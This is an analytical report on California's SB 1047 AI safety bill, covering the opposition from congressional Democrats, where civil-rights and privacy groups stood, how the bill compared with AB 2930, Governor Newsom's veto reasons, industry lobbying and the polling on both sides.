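The legislature, where Democrats held large majorities in both houses, passed the bill despite the letters. The roll call on FastDemocracy shows that Rivas voted for it nine days after Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to him. Matt Haney and Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco in the Assembly, also voted for it. Because the city's state legislators backed a bill that its congresswoman opposed, the split is hard to explain by local interests alone.

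Not all of the congressional delegation opposed the bill. Of California's 40 House Democrats, 31 neither signed the letter to Newsom nor issued a well-publicised statement like Pelosi's. They may have supported the bill, or just followed the custom of staying out of state business.

Part of the disagreement came from different approaches to lawmaking. Wiener said in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* that California tends to pass separate bills on separate problems rather than one comprehensive law. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, including some on deepfakes, and a state legislator could vote for those as well as SB 1047. Lofgren and her colleagues judged SB 1047 more as if it were California's only AI law, and by that standard it left out a great deal.

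San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, sided with Pelosi despite being a longtime ally of Wiener. In a letter on 26 August, Breed agreed with the bill's overall intent but wanted more consultation and no "unnecessary bureaucracy". Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters* reports that her office could not be reached to explain which bureaucracy she meant. The most obvious candidate was the proposed Frontier Model Division, which Wiener had already dropped, though the Board of Frontier Models and the yearly audits remained. Wiener replied that he respectfully disagreed and would keep working with her on housing and transport.

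### Donations, local jobs or conviction?

Supporters of the bill suspected that political donations motivated the opposition. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million from the industry over their careers, nearly half of what their 20 largest contributors had given them. Google was the biggest source, at almost $1 million. He added that a watchdog had once asked Pelosi to negotiate Lofgren's withdrawal from antitrust oversight because Lofgren's daughter was a lawyer at Google.

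Lovely was writing an opinion article and clearly favoured the bill, but the sums are large enough to matter. They are also easy to misread, because federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so money listed under a company's name comes from its employees and its political committee. Any long-serving representative of Silicon Valley will receive a lot from Google employees. Eshoo was also retiring from Congress that year, so she had no next campaign to pay for.

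Local employers are a simpler explanation for the same three members' opposition. Lofgren called technology the engine of California's prosperity, particularly in the Bay Area, and Khanna introduced himself as Silicon Valley's representative. Neither explanation fits the other five signers as well. Their districts were in or around Sacramento, Los Angeles, Orange County and San Diego, and Lovely gave no donation figures for them. They may have trusted Lofgren's judgement on a technical subject that her committee handled.

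Lovely also reported that Pelosi's husband had owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson said that Pelosi owned no shares herself and had no part in the transactions. Another theory was that she wanted to weaken Wiener, whom many people expected to run for her seat, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* repeats the theory but calls it conspiratorial, and nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

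The lawmakers' motives were less clear than Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* claims when it calls them "transparent". Lofgren and Eshoo gave detailed reasons, acknowledged the amendments, and praised whistleblower protections that the largest companies had barely mentioned in their own letters. They had no need to do any of this if they only wanted to please Google. The mistake about kill switches suggests that Lofgren had listened closely to the bill's critics, but she could have done so out of conviction or for money.

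The members said they objected on grounds of evidence and jurisdiction. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government, and that Congress and the administration were "both moving". Her committee had advanced nine AI bills in the preceding weeks. But all nine faced an uncertain future in the House, and no committee had passed anything with the scope of SB 1047, as KQED noted.

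After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and the members of Congress who had sought it to lead on the parts of SB 1047 they had liked. The group called for a federal law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). The following May, when the House was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, a bipartisan group of California legislators wrote to the House leaders of both parties to object (Members of the California Legislature, 2025).

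## Where did civil-rights, privacy and AI ethics groups stand?

Civil-rights, privacy and AI ethics groups never took a common position on SB 1047. Some supported it, two privacy groups offered conditional support, and the founders of another nonprofit lost faith in the bill because they thought industry had gutted it.

The committees recorded no position from several of the best-known groups. These include ACLU California Action, which lobbies for the state's branches of the American Civil Liberties Union, the racial-justice organisation Color of Change, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. They also include two institutes that study the social effects of AI, the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). None of the five is on the lists of supporters that legislative staff published between April and August, or in any of the four categories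 on the list that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published for its hearing on 18 June.

| Group | Position on SB 1047 | Date in 2024 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Watchdog | Support | By 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee's list; its own support letter |
| TechEquity | Support | By 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee's list |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Support | 19 September | Joint letter to Newsom |
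| Accountable Tech | Support | After the veto | Remarks to a newspaper |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended, but without the safety rules | 26 March to 18 June | Letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee; Assembly hearing |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | 18 June | Assembly privacy committee's list |
| Transparency Coalition | Critical, after early sympathy | 23 August | Article by its founders |
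| ACLU California Action, AI Now Institute, Color of Change, Common Sense Media, DAIR | No position found | April to August | On none of the lists described above |

One could add the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation to the supporters, since both worried mainly about who technology hurts or leaves out.

The five groups in the last row may still have expressed a view outside the committees. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, was not on any of the lists either. But after the veto, its policy director, Kaili Lambe, told The Hill that the bill would have put safeguards on "some of the biggest and scariest unknown potential uses of AI", an argument that an AI safety group could also have made.

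### Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity

Consumer Watchdog explained its support for the bill in early July in *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*. Justin Kloczko, who follows technology and privacy for the group, wrote that AI developers had already promised to do most of what the bill required but didn't want to be held to it. "This bill is calling their bluff," he wrote. He asked readers to imagine that lawmakers had, 20 years earlier, made Facebook show that its products were safe.

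Kloczko was less enthusiastic by mid-August. In Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, he described the amendments that followed Anthropic's letter. He thought the bill's framework was still intact and again linked to the group's support letter. But he mentioned critics on the left who found Wiener too close to technology companies, partly because the bill relied on those companies to report their own safety practices.

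In early September he seemed to go further. He called a bill on browser privacy settings a "no-brainer to sign" and said Newsom should sign another on self-driving cars, before introducing SB 1047 with "Then it's a tough call."

Kloczko probably meant that the decision would be hard for Newsom, though he could also have meant that Consumer Watchdog was no longer sure about the bill. Consumer Watchdog's article *Will Newsom Sign These Tech Bills?* was about what the governor would do, and most of its passage on SB 1047 described the companies lobbying him. Kloczko still thought the bill's main purpose had survived, and he expected California to remain the centre of the technology industry if it became law. But he didn't ask Newsom to sign it, although he had asked him to sign the other two.

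TechEquity's reasons are less clear, but the published principles that Assembly staff quoted in June fit SB 1047 quite well. One is that developers and sellers of AI should have to show that their tools do no harm, and another is that concentrated power requires action. A group could apply both principles to the largest models without deciding that bioweapons mattered more than biased hiring.

### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted

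The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, had more than 30,000 active donors and members. In *S.B. 1047* (2024), a letter of 26 March to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, it took a position of "support if amended". It wanted the bill amended to "focus on the creation of CalCompute", the public computing cluster.

EFF would therefore have supported the bill if Wiener had removed the rules on catastrophic risk and kept the provisions on low-cost computing for researchers and startups. Two of the three sponsors had backed the bill mainly for those rules. On its own, the label "support if amended" on a committee list made EFF look much closer to the sponsors than it was.

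Hayley Tsukayama, who wrote the letter, devoted much of it to the bill's vague wording. The March version counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident if no user had asked for it, but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also covered threats of "comparable severity" to those it listed, and Tsukayama asked who would decide what was comparable, and by what measure. She feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply.

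These were fair criticisms of the March text, which set no minimum training cost and so might have reached smaller developers. By June, the bill had dropped the first two phrases, and an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. The clause on comparable harms remained in the final bill.

EFF made a weaker argument when it objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety judgements turned out to be wrong, because the crime was perjury. It acknowledged that developers would have 30 days to correct errors made in good faith, but said problems might take longer to appear. It also used Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email example to argue that a developer can't control what people do with a model. EFF did agree that developers should assess the risks of their systems, and said this "should be standard".

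EFF objected on privacy grounds to the bill's requirements for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have had to collect information about certain customers, keep the records for seven years and give them to the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General on request. Under the June text, the records included customers' IP addresses and the time of each visit. EFF also thought the bill did not make clear how state agencies could demand the records or order a shutdown, and that this might let the government interfere with models people were using lawfully.

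The rule posed little threat to ordinary people's privacy because it applied only to the very largest customers, though a privacy group had good reason to want limits on such a power.

EFF also objected to the bill's focus on long-term catastrophe, which it wrote "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". There is some evidence for this. At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin said of SB 1047 that "this is all we've been hearing about for the last six months", according to the transcript in CalMatters. However, the committee holding that hearing received 22 AI bills in 2024, and many became law. SB 1047 may have taken up legislators' time and newspaper space, but they still passed laws on deepfakes, training data and health insurers' use of AI.

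EFF liked only one part of the bill, CalCompute, and its support for that was conditional. It wanted the state to fund the cluster fully so that contracts or secret agreements would not make the project dependent on the companies it was meant to compete with.

EFF's position was still "support if amended" on 18 June, when its lobbyist, Danielle Kando-Kaiser, stated it at the Assembly hearing and thanked Wiener for the conversation. She did so from the line of opponents, and the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said this had thrown her off.

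That is the last known statement of EFF's position. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty and the Frontier Model Division, two of the things EFF had criticized. But they kept the safety rules, and by then the plan for CalCompute had shrunk. This was nearly the opposite of EFF's main request, so the amendments probably didn't win its support.

Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, took the same formal position in June. Committee staff printed no reason for the group's position, so Oakland Privacy may have wanted much smaller changes than EFF did.

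### Why the Transparency Coalition called the bill a lapdog

By 23 August, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, the founders of the Transparency Coalition, had almost the opposite complaint. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". Their nonprofit wants AI companies to disclose more about their systems and training data. In February, they had admired the bill even though it did nothing about training data, because it made developers legally responsible for preventing critical harm and gave the state ways to enforce that duty.

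Their two main reasons were that the bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division and no longer let the Attorney General sue a negligent developer before something went wrong. They compared the second change to letting an oil company neglect safety on its drilling rigs and suing it only after a spill.

The comparison was partly right. The Attorney General could no longer seek a fine for carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone, and the fear of such a fine might have made developers more careful. But the state could still ask a court to order a developer to comply. Eleveld and Jaisimha also wrote that "requirements became suggestions", which was wrong because developers still had to write and follow a safety protocol. The outside audits would have started two years earlier than under the June version.

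Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill had been "light-touch" from its earliest stages. He credited the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and did not mention civil-rights or privacy groups.

Wiener could hardly have satisfied both EFF and the Transparency Coalition. EFF wanted the safety rules removed and worried about the Frontier Model Division's access to customer records. The Coalition regretted losing the Division and wanted stronger penalties for breaking the safety rules. Both groups were suspicious of industry influence, since EFF's letter had also asked for protection against "industry capture".

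The Coalition did not ask legislators to defeat the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha hoped that the bill, if it passed, would be a foundation for stronger laws, but they feared that legislators would decide they had dealt with AI and move on. They preferred AB 2013, Irwin's bill on training data, which Newsom later signed.

### AB 2930, the bill on algorithmic discrimination

Many civil-rights and consumer groups spent the same months on AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's bill about software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical treatment. Companies and public agencies that made or used such tools would have had to test them for discrimination, tell people when a tool was being used to assess them, explain the result and let them correct mistakes in their data. If a test found a reasonable risk of discrimination, nobody could have used the tool until that risk had been addressed.

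Unlike SB 1047, this bill addressed harm that people had already suffered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the staff analysis for an April hearing, described an Amazon hiring system that had learned from ten years of mostly male applications to exclude women. It also cited an investigation of mortgage decisions in 2019, which found lenders 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones.

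In Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), a joint letter of 3 April, worker, consumer and civil-rights groups offered to support AB 2930 only if Bauer-Kahan changed it. Their requests included independent auditors, stronger enforcement, and a way to stop companies from escaping the rules by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. Bauer-Kahan's April amendments responded to three of their five main requests. Later changes won over more of the groups, including Consumer Reports, which moved to full support.

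On 15 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to employment, removing housing, health care and financial services, according to Consumer Watchdog. The committee also took out state and local agencies and the Attorney General's power to enforce the law. The groups had asked Bauer-Kahan in April to leave out part of that employment coverage. Senators amended the bill again on 28 August, according to its history on Plural Policy. It never reached a final vote and went to the inactive file on 31 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024).

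### How much did the two lists of supporters overlap?

AB 2930 and SB 1047 had few supporters in common. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the analysis of AB 2930 for a hearing on 2 July, lists 13 supporters, counting separately two names that staff had run together. Only one of them, Economic Security California Action, was among SB 1047's 39 full supporters on 18 June. A second, TechEquity, appears on SB 1047's list of 2 July.

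The table compares positions on the two bills. "Not listed" means that a group did not appear in the committee lists described here, which for AB 2930 are the April and July lists.

| Group | SB 1047 | AB 2930 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Support if amended in April, support in July |
| TechEquity | Support from July | Support if amended in April, support in July |
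| SEIU California | Support from June | Support if amended in April |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support if amended in April |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Opposed |
| ACLU California Action | Not listed | Opposed in July |
| Consumer Reports, Center for Democracy and Technology, Greenlining Institute | Not listed | Support if amended in April, support in July |
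| AI Now Institute, DAIR, Color of Change, Common Sense Media, Accountable Tech | Not listed | Not listed |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice | Sponsors | Not listed |

SEIU California and Oakland Privacy were missing from AB 2930's July list, but they hadn't necessarily stopped supporting the bill. The list had no category for conditional support, even though staff mentioned elsewhere in the same analysis that the state nurses' association still held that position.

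None of the AI safety organisations that backed SB 1047 was on either of the AB 2930 lists, and most civil-rights groups were likewise silent on SB 1047. Even Encode Justice, which started out by fighting biased bail algorithms, was missing from the AB 2930 lists. It seems more likely that most groups on both sides worked on the subject they knew than that they stayed silent out of hostility.

Industry was less divided. Eight of the 19 organisations that opposed SB 1047 in June, including CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, had also opposed AB 2930 in April, whereas the coalitions supporting the two bills had almost no members in common. But Microsoft supported AB 2930, as did Workday, which sells software for managing employees.

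Unlike the groups that preferred AB 2930, EFF and the ACLU opposed it. EFF called it a one-size-fits-all answer to a problem too complex for a single set of standards, and had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. EFF was sceptical of broad AI rules even when they dealt with present harms, so its doubts about SB 1047 can't have come only from a dislike of talk about catastrophe. Staff printed no reason for the ACLU's opposition.

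### Why did so many groups stay out?

AI Now, DAIR, Color of Change and Common Sense Media were missing from the lists for both SB 1047 and AB 2930, so their absence is poor evidence that they disliked SB 1047 in particular. AI Now and DAIR are research institutes, which have less reason than lobbying groups to register positions on state bills.

The committee lists don't establish whether Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, or Emily Bender opposed SB 1047, because the lists consist almost entirely of organisations. Bender's testimony to Congress doesn't establish her position either, because it predates the bill. Both are well-known critics of warnings about AI catastrophe, but a researcher could dislike those warnings without opposing a bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster.

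The more significant absences are the ACLU, Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Greenlining Institute, which works on racial and economic justice. They followed AI legislation in Sacramento closely enough to take a position on AB 2930, so they must have known about SB 1047.

Some of these groups may have disagreed with SB 1047's supporters about which risks mattered. EFF said so openly. The groups backing AB 2930 came close in a joint statement to the Senate committee, where they called generative AI "a new piece of the puzzle" and stressed that automated decision tools had been in their communities for much longer. But they were arguing for their own bill and did not criticise SB 1047. TechEquity and Economic Security California Action supported both bills, so a group could worry about discrimination and still take catastrophic risk seriously.

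What these groups wrote shows little sign of distrust toward the bill's sponsors, although such distrust is a popular explanation for their positions. EFF thanked the sponsors for their "open" discussions and praised their aim of promoting competition. Eleveld and Jaisimha blamed the technology lobby for ruining the bill, and the critics Kloczko mentioned distrusted Wiener. Some groups may still have distrusted the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in private.

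AB 2930 also suggests that groups would work on a bill despite its suspicious origin. Kloczko reported that Workday had circulated a confidential model bill to legislators in several states and that AB 2930 had contained similar language. When Bauer-Kahan introduced it, a Workday lobbyist said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Privacy advocates criticised the bill, and some opposed it, but Consumer Reports and its allies negotiated for months to improve it because they cared about the subject.

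The groups' shortage of staff probably mattered too. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*, the committee received 96 bills in 2024, including 22 on AI, 15 on privacy and 12 on internet platforms, apps and connected devices. The committee's staff noted that EFF, Oakland Privacy and TechEquity all supported a bill on how the state buys automated decision tools, which had no opponents. A small group could reasonably prefer to spend its time on that bill.

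Overlapping schedules made it harder for groups to work on both SB 1047 and AB 2930. The bills had hearings in opposite houses on 2 July and again on 15 August. On 28 August, the Assembly passed SB 1047 while the Senate was amending AB 2930. Even SEIU, a large union, had scheduling trouble. Its lobbyist, Kimberly Rosenberger, missed her turn among the supporters at the June hearing and had to speak after the opponents because, she explained, she was "trying to be in two places at once".

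A full schedule and other priorities therefore explain silence through the end of August well, at least for the groups trying to save AB 2930, but they explain silence in September less well. AB 2930 was dead by then, Newsom had four weeks left to decide on SB 1047, and a letter to him would have taken little time. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for both SB 1047 and AB 2013 in a single letter. Consumer Reports or the Greenlining Institute may also have written to him, but the committee lists stop too early to tell. If they didn't, they may have been busy asking him to sign other bills, but it is just as likely that by then they had doubts about SB 1047 or didn't much care whether he signed it.

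## Why did Governor Newsom say he vetoed the bill, and what pressure was he under?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline, but he accepted much of its supporters' case. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face clear, enforceable consequences. He also thought a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked him in August for a veto, arguing partly that the bill would duplicate federal work, and OpenAI and several House Democrats had made similar arguments. Newsom mostly rejected that reasoning and objected to the bill's design.

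### A threshold based on size and cost

Newsom thought the law should regulate AI systems according to their actual risks rather than the money and computing power used to build them. Because SB 1047 covered only the largest models, he feared it would give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally or more dangerous.

This exasperated the bill's supporters, because many opponents had complained that it covered too much. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, had warned about the bill's effect on small developers in its interview *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*. Astral Codex Ten said that nobody had opposed the bill for regulating too few small models. That was an exaggeration, since CalChamber had objected that the bill would miss small, dangerous models, though it wasn't asking the state to regulate them.

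Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for going too far and for not going far enough. But a rule can be too strict for some models and too lenient for others if it sorts them by the wrong feature. A commenter in *Gavin Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, read the veto message this way and doubted that Newsom's real reason was that the bill was too weak. This reading seems right, and it makes Newsom's objection more coherent than the bill's supporters allowed.

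The better reply is that the veto left large models without these rules and did nothing about small ones, whereas California could have enacted SB 1047 and dealt with small models later. Newsom also wanted a framework that could adapt, and the bill would have let the state update its computing thresholds from 2027. He gave no evidence that an incomplete law would make people more complacent than no law. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so he evidently didn't object to such a threshold in every law.

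### Risky settings, critical decisions and sensitive data

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data. He said it instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The law firm Covington & Burling compared his focus on how models are used to Colorado's SB 205, a risk-based AI law. Some ethics-aligned critics of the bill had asked for a similar approach.

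Like the industry's proposal to regulate uses, these tests work better for hiring software than for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone trying to make a pathogen could ask an ordinary chatbot for help at home, without using sensitive data or relying on the model for an official decision. The same model may also summarise other people's emails, so its developer can't exempt the basic functions and test only the dangerous ones.

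Astral Codex Ten considered a generous reading of Newsom's veto message, in which the company that adapts a model for a particular job should be responsible for that job. This could work for a company that fine-tunes a model to do paralegal work, but not for a terrorist group that fine-tunes one for an attack, because the group won't obey California's rules. Zvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a state that lets companies develop systems unsafely will struggle to control what people do with them afterwards.

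Newsom was right that a developer would have faced the same audits and paperwork even if customers used its model only for routine tasks. But the developer would already have spent more than $100 million on training, and could hardly have known in advance that all its customers would stick to routine tasks.

### The demand for evidence

Newsom's last objection was that the bill wasn't based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He apparently meant a study of how fast these systems were improving and what they could probably do next. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing, and to his administration's work on threats to California's power grid and other infrastructure. Lofgren had also called for rules based on empirical data.

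In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped write it. His argument relied mostly on the researchers' credentials, and the case for the bill did rest on a forecast about future models.

A stronger answer for supporters was that SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, by making developers test their largest models and submit to outside audits. Nobody can have the same evidence about a future catastrophe as about past harm. Newsom accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, but he didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

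Wiener also complained that Newsom had raised these objections too late. He told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the legislature. By contrast, Newsom said he had offered several amendments to a bill about driverless trucks, which he vetoed the same weekend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). If Wiener's account is right, Newsom made less effort to fix SB 1047 than one would expect from a governor who agreed with its aims.

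### What Newsom said before the veto

Newsom had already expressed doubts about the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference in San Francisco run by the software company Salesforce. He had 38 AI bills to sign or veto, according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), but he singled out SB 1047, citing its "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and couldn't "solve for everything".

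Newsom was also worried about business. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He described some of the other AI bills as "more surgical". But he suggested people had probably exaggerated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more concerned about what several misguided bills might do over a few years.

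Newsom did not mention open-source AI in his veto message, though it had been his most specific worry 12 days earlier. He did warn about holding back innovation, so he may have thought that covered open source. Still, the message probably doesn't include all his reasons.

At the conference, Newsom signed bills against election deepfakes on stage. The same day, Wiener held a virtual press conference at which the National Organization for Women (NOW), youth groups and doctors urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, a news report reproduced by NOW.

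Newsom also said the bill had "created its own weather system", according to the Los Angeles Times. He called it a rare kind of bill where the decision depends on who phoned last and how persuasive they were. He was probably exaggerating to show how divided people were, but if he meant it literally, access to him mattered a lot.

### What he did on the day of the veto

Newsom paired the veto with a list of other measures. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the number of AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days as 17 but lists 18, on subjects from deepfakes to AI lessons in schools.

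Of the AI bills Newsom signed, the closest to SB 1047 was SB 896, which he signed on the day of the veto. It required the state's emergency services office to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through attacks that could cause mass casualties. Newsom told the office to examine water systems over the next year and communications soon after. But SB 896 did not require AI developers to test or secure their models.

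Consumer Watchdog was unimpressed by the list and complained that Newsom had "listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world".

He also announced that three academics would help lead the state's work on AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the resulting body the California AI Policy Working Group. The group was to produce the kind of evidence Newsom had found lacking by analysing the abilities and risks of frontier models.

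Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action found it "ironic" that Newsom had chosen Li, who had spoken out against the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news article. Li replied that the state needed people who were building AI, and that large technology companies had conflicts of interest too. Her reply was a fair defence of including startup founders, but it didn't address Olle's complaint about Li's opposition to SB 1047.

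### How much did industry spend on lobbying?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for lobbying spending on SB 1047 alone. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California officials in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, but this covered dozens of policies.

Google's spending then rose to about $10.7 million between July and September, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*. Google paid $9.75 million of that to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies pay for news. Roughly $1 million was left for everything else, and Google reported lobbying on more than 30 bills, so the total is a poor measure of the fight over SB 1047. Amazon spent more than $918,000 in the same quarter and Meta nearly $366,000.

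Wiener told LAist that Google's lobbying on his bill was "not a tidal wave" and took place more online than in the Capitol. Olle accused wealthy technology companies of running a "multi-million dollar campaign". She may have been right if she counted advertising, events and investors' work, but the lobbying figures don't establish it.

### The people with access to Newsom

Opponents also hired lobbyists who knew the governor. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to seek a veto. Many Californians had heard of Kinney because Newsom had gone to his birthday dinner at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant, in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. No published account describes what either lobbyist said to Newsom.

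Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies, gave $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall, according to Astral Codex Ten. Capitol Weekly described him as someone Newsom listens to "on all things tech". Transformer wrote that Conway reportedly lobbied hard against SB 1047 and seemed to threaten Wiener's career. The donation and his opposition are well established, but the threat is hearsay. His investments don't fully explain his position, since he owned stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which disagreed about the bill.

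Newsom had ties to the technology industry before this dispute. The founders of Google attended his wedding in 2008, and Marc Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is the godfather of his oldest child. But Newsom didn't always side with technology companies. In 2024, he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the opposition of trade groups representing Meta, Google and others.

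California also depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, many of whom work in technology. NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, asked Newsom for a veto on 12 September and warned of "far reaching implications for state revenues". Even without pressure from donors, Newsom had reason to worry about losing the industry, though no one had shown that SB 1047 would drive it away.

Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, had opposed the bill in August. Garrison Lovely guessed in The Guardian that her statement was probably the bill's "death knell". She praised the veto less than an hour after Newsom announced it, but that doesn't show that she influenced his decision.

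### Unions, artists and callers

SAG-AFTRA, SEIU California, the artists and, by the sponsors' count, just over 4,000 callers urged Newsom to sign the bill. SEIU and the actors could give him useful support in a future campaign, so he had reason to take this pressure seriously.

But Newsom had disappointed unions before when he thought innovation was at stake. The Teamsters had twice persuaded the legislature to pass a bill requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks, and he vetoed both. Lorena Gonzalez of the state's labour federation told the Los Angeles Times that his favourite word was "innovation". He had also just signed the two digital replica bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted most.

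### What the polls found

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on how the questions were asked. In May, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey*. The pollsters described a proposal to require companies to test their most powerful AI for risks such as biological weapons or a power-grid shutdown, and to add reasonable safeguards. They gave no arguments against it, and 77% of respondents supported it.

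CalChamber's poll was slanted much further in the opposite direction. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, told respondents that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". He added that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs away, and gave no argument in favour of the bill. Just before this question, he had told respondents that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. CalChamber defended the question about SB 1047 as based on the bill's own penalties, but only a company that had spent at least $100 million training a model could face a fine on that scale.

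The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, presented arguments from both sides and found 59% support for the bill. AIPI's *Poll* reported 65% support a month later, and AIPI found 70% in late August. To answer critics of its earlier polls, AIPI then wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. Its wording, published in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, described the bill's audits, new state board and possible lawsuits, then opponents' fears for open-source AI and supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

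The last poll from a sponsor, reported in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), surveyed voters nationwide, most of whom Newsom did not represent.

| Dates in 2024 | Commissioned by | Sample | What respondents heard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and catastrophic risks; no opposing arguments | 77% support |
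| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Tests and liability, with both sides' arguments | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Wording of the main question absent from AIPI's summary | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| 9–12 August | CalChamber | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines on startups and companies leaving; no supporting arguments | 28% support, 46% oppose |
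| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Wording absent from the press release | 80% want Newsom to sign |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's main duties, with both sides' arguments | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The poll with Ball is the best guide, because someone on each side agreed to the wording. It suggests that a clear majority of Californians liked the bill once they heard what it did. But their support was fairly soft. When the pollsters listed prominent people and groups on each side, only 48% agreed more with the supporters, and 33% with the opponents.

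Few voters seem to have cared enough to make a veto dangerous for Newsom. In a July AIPI poll, 47% said a state legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote at the next election. 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator, but people often overestimate how much a single issue will sway them. Newsom was also in his final term as governor.

### Competing explanations of the veto

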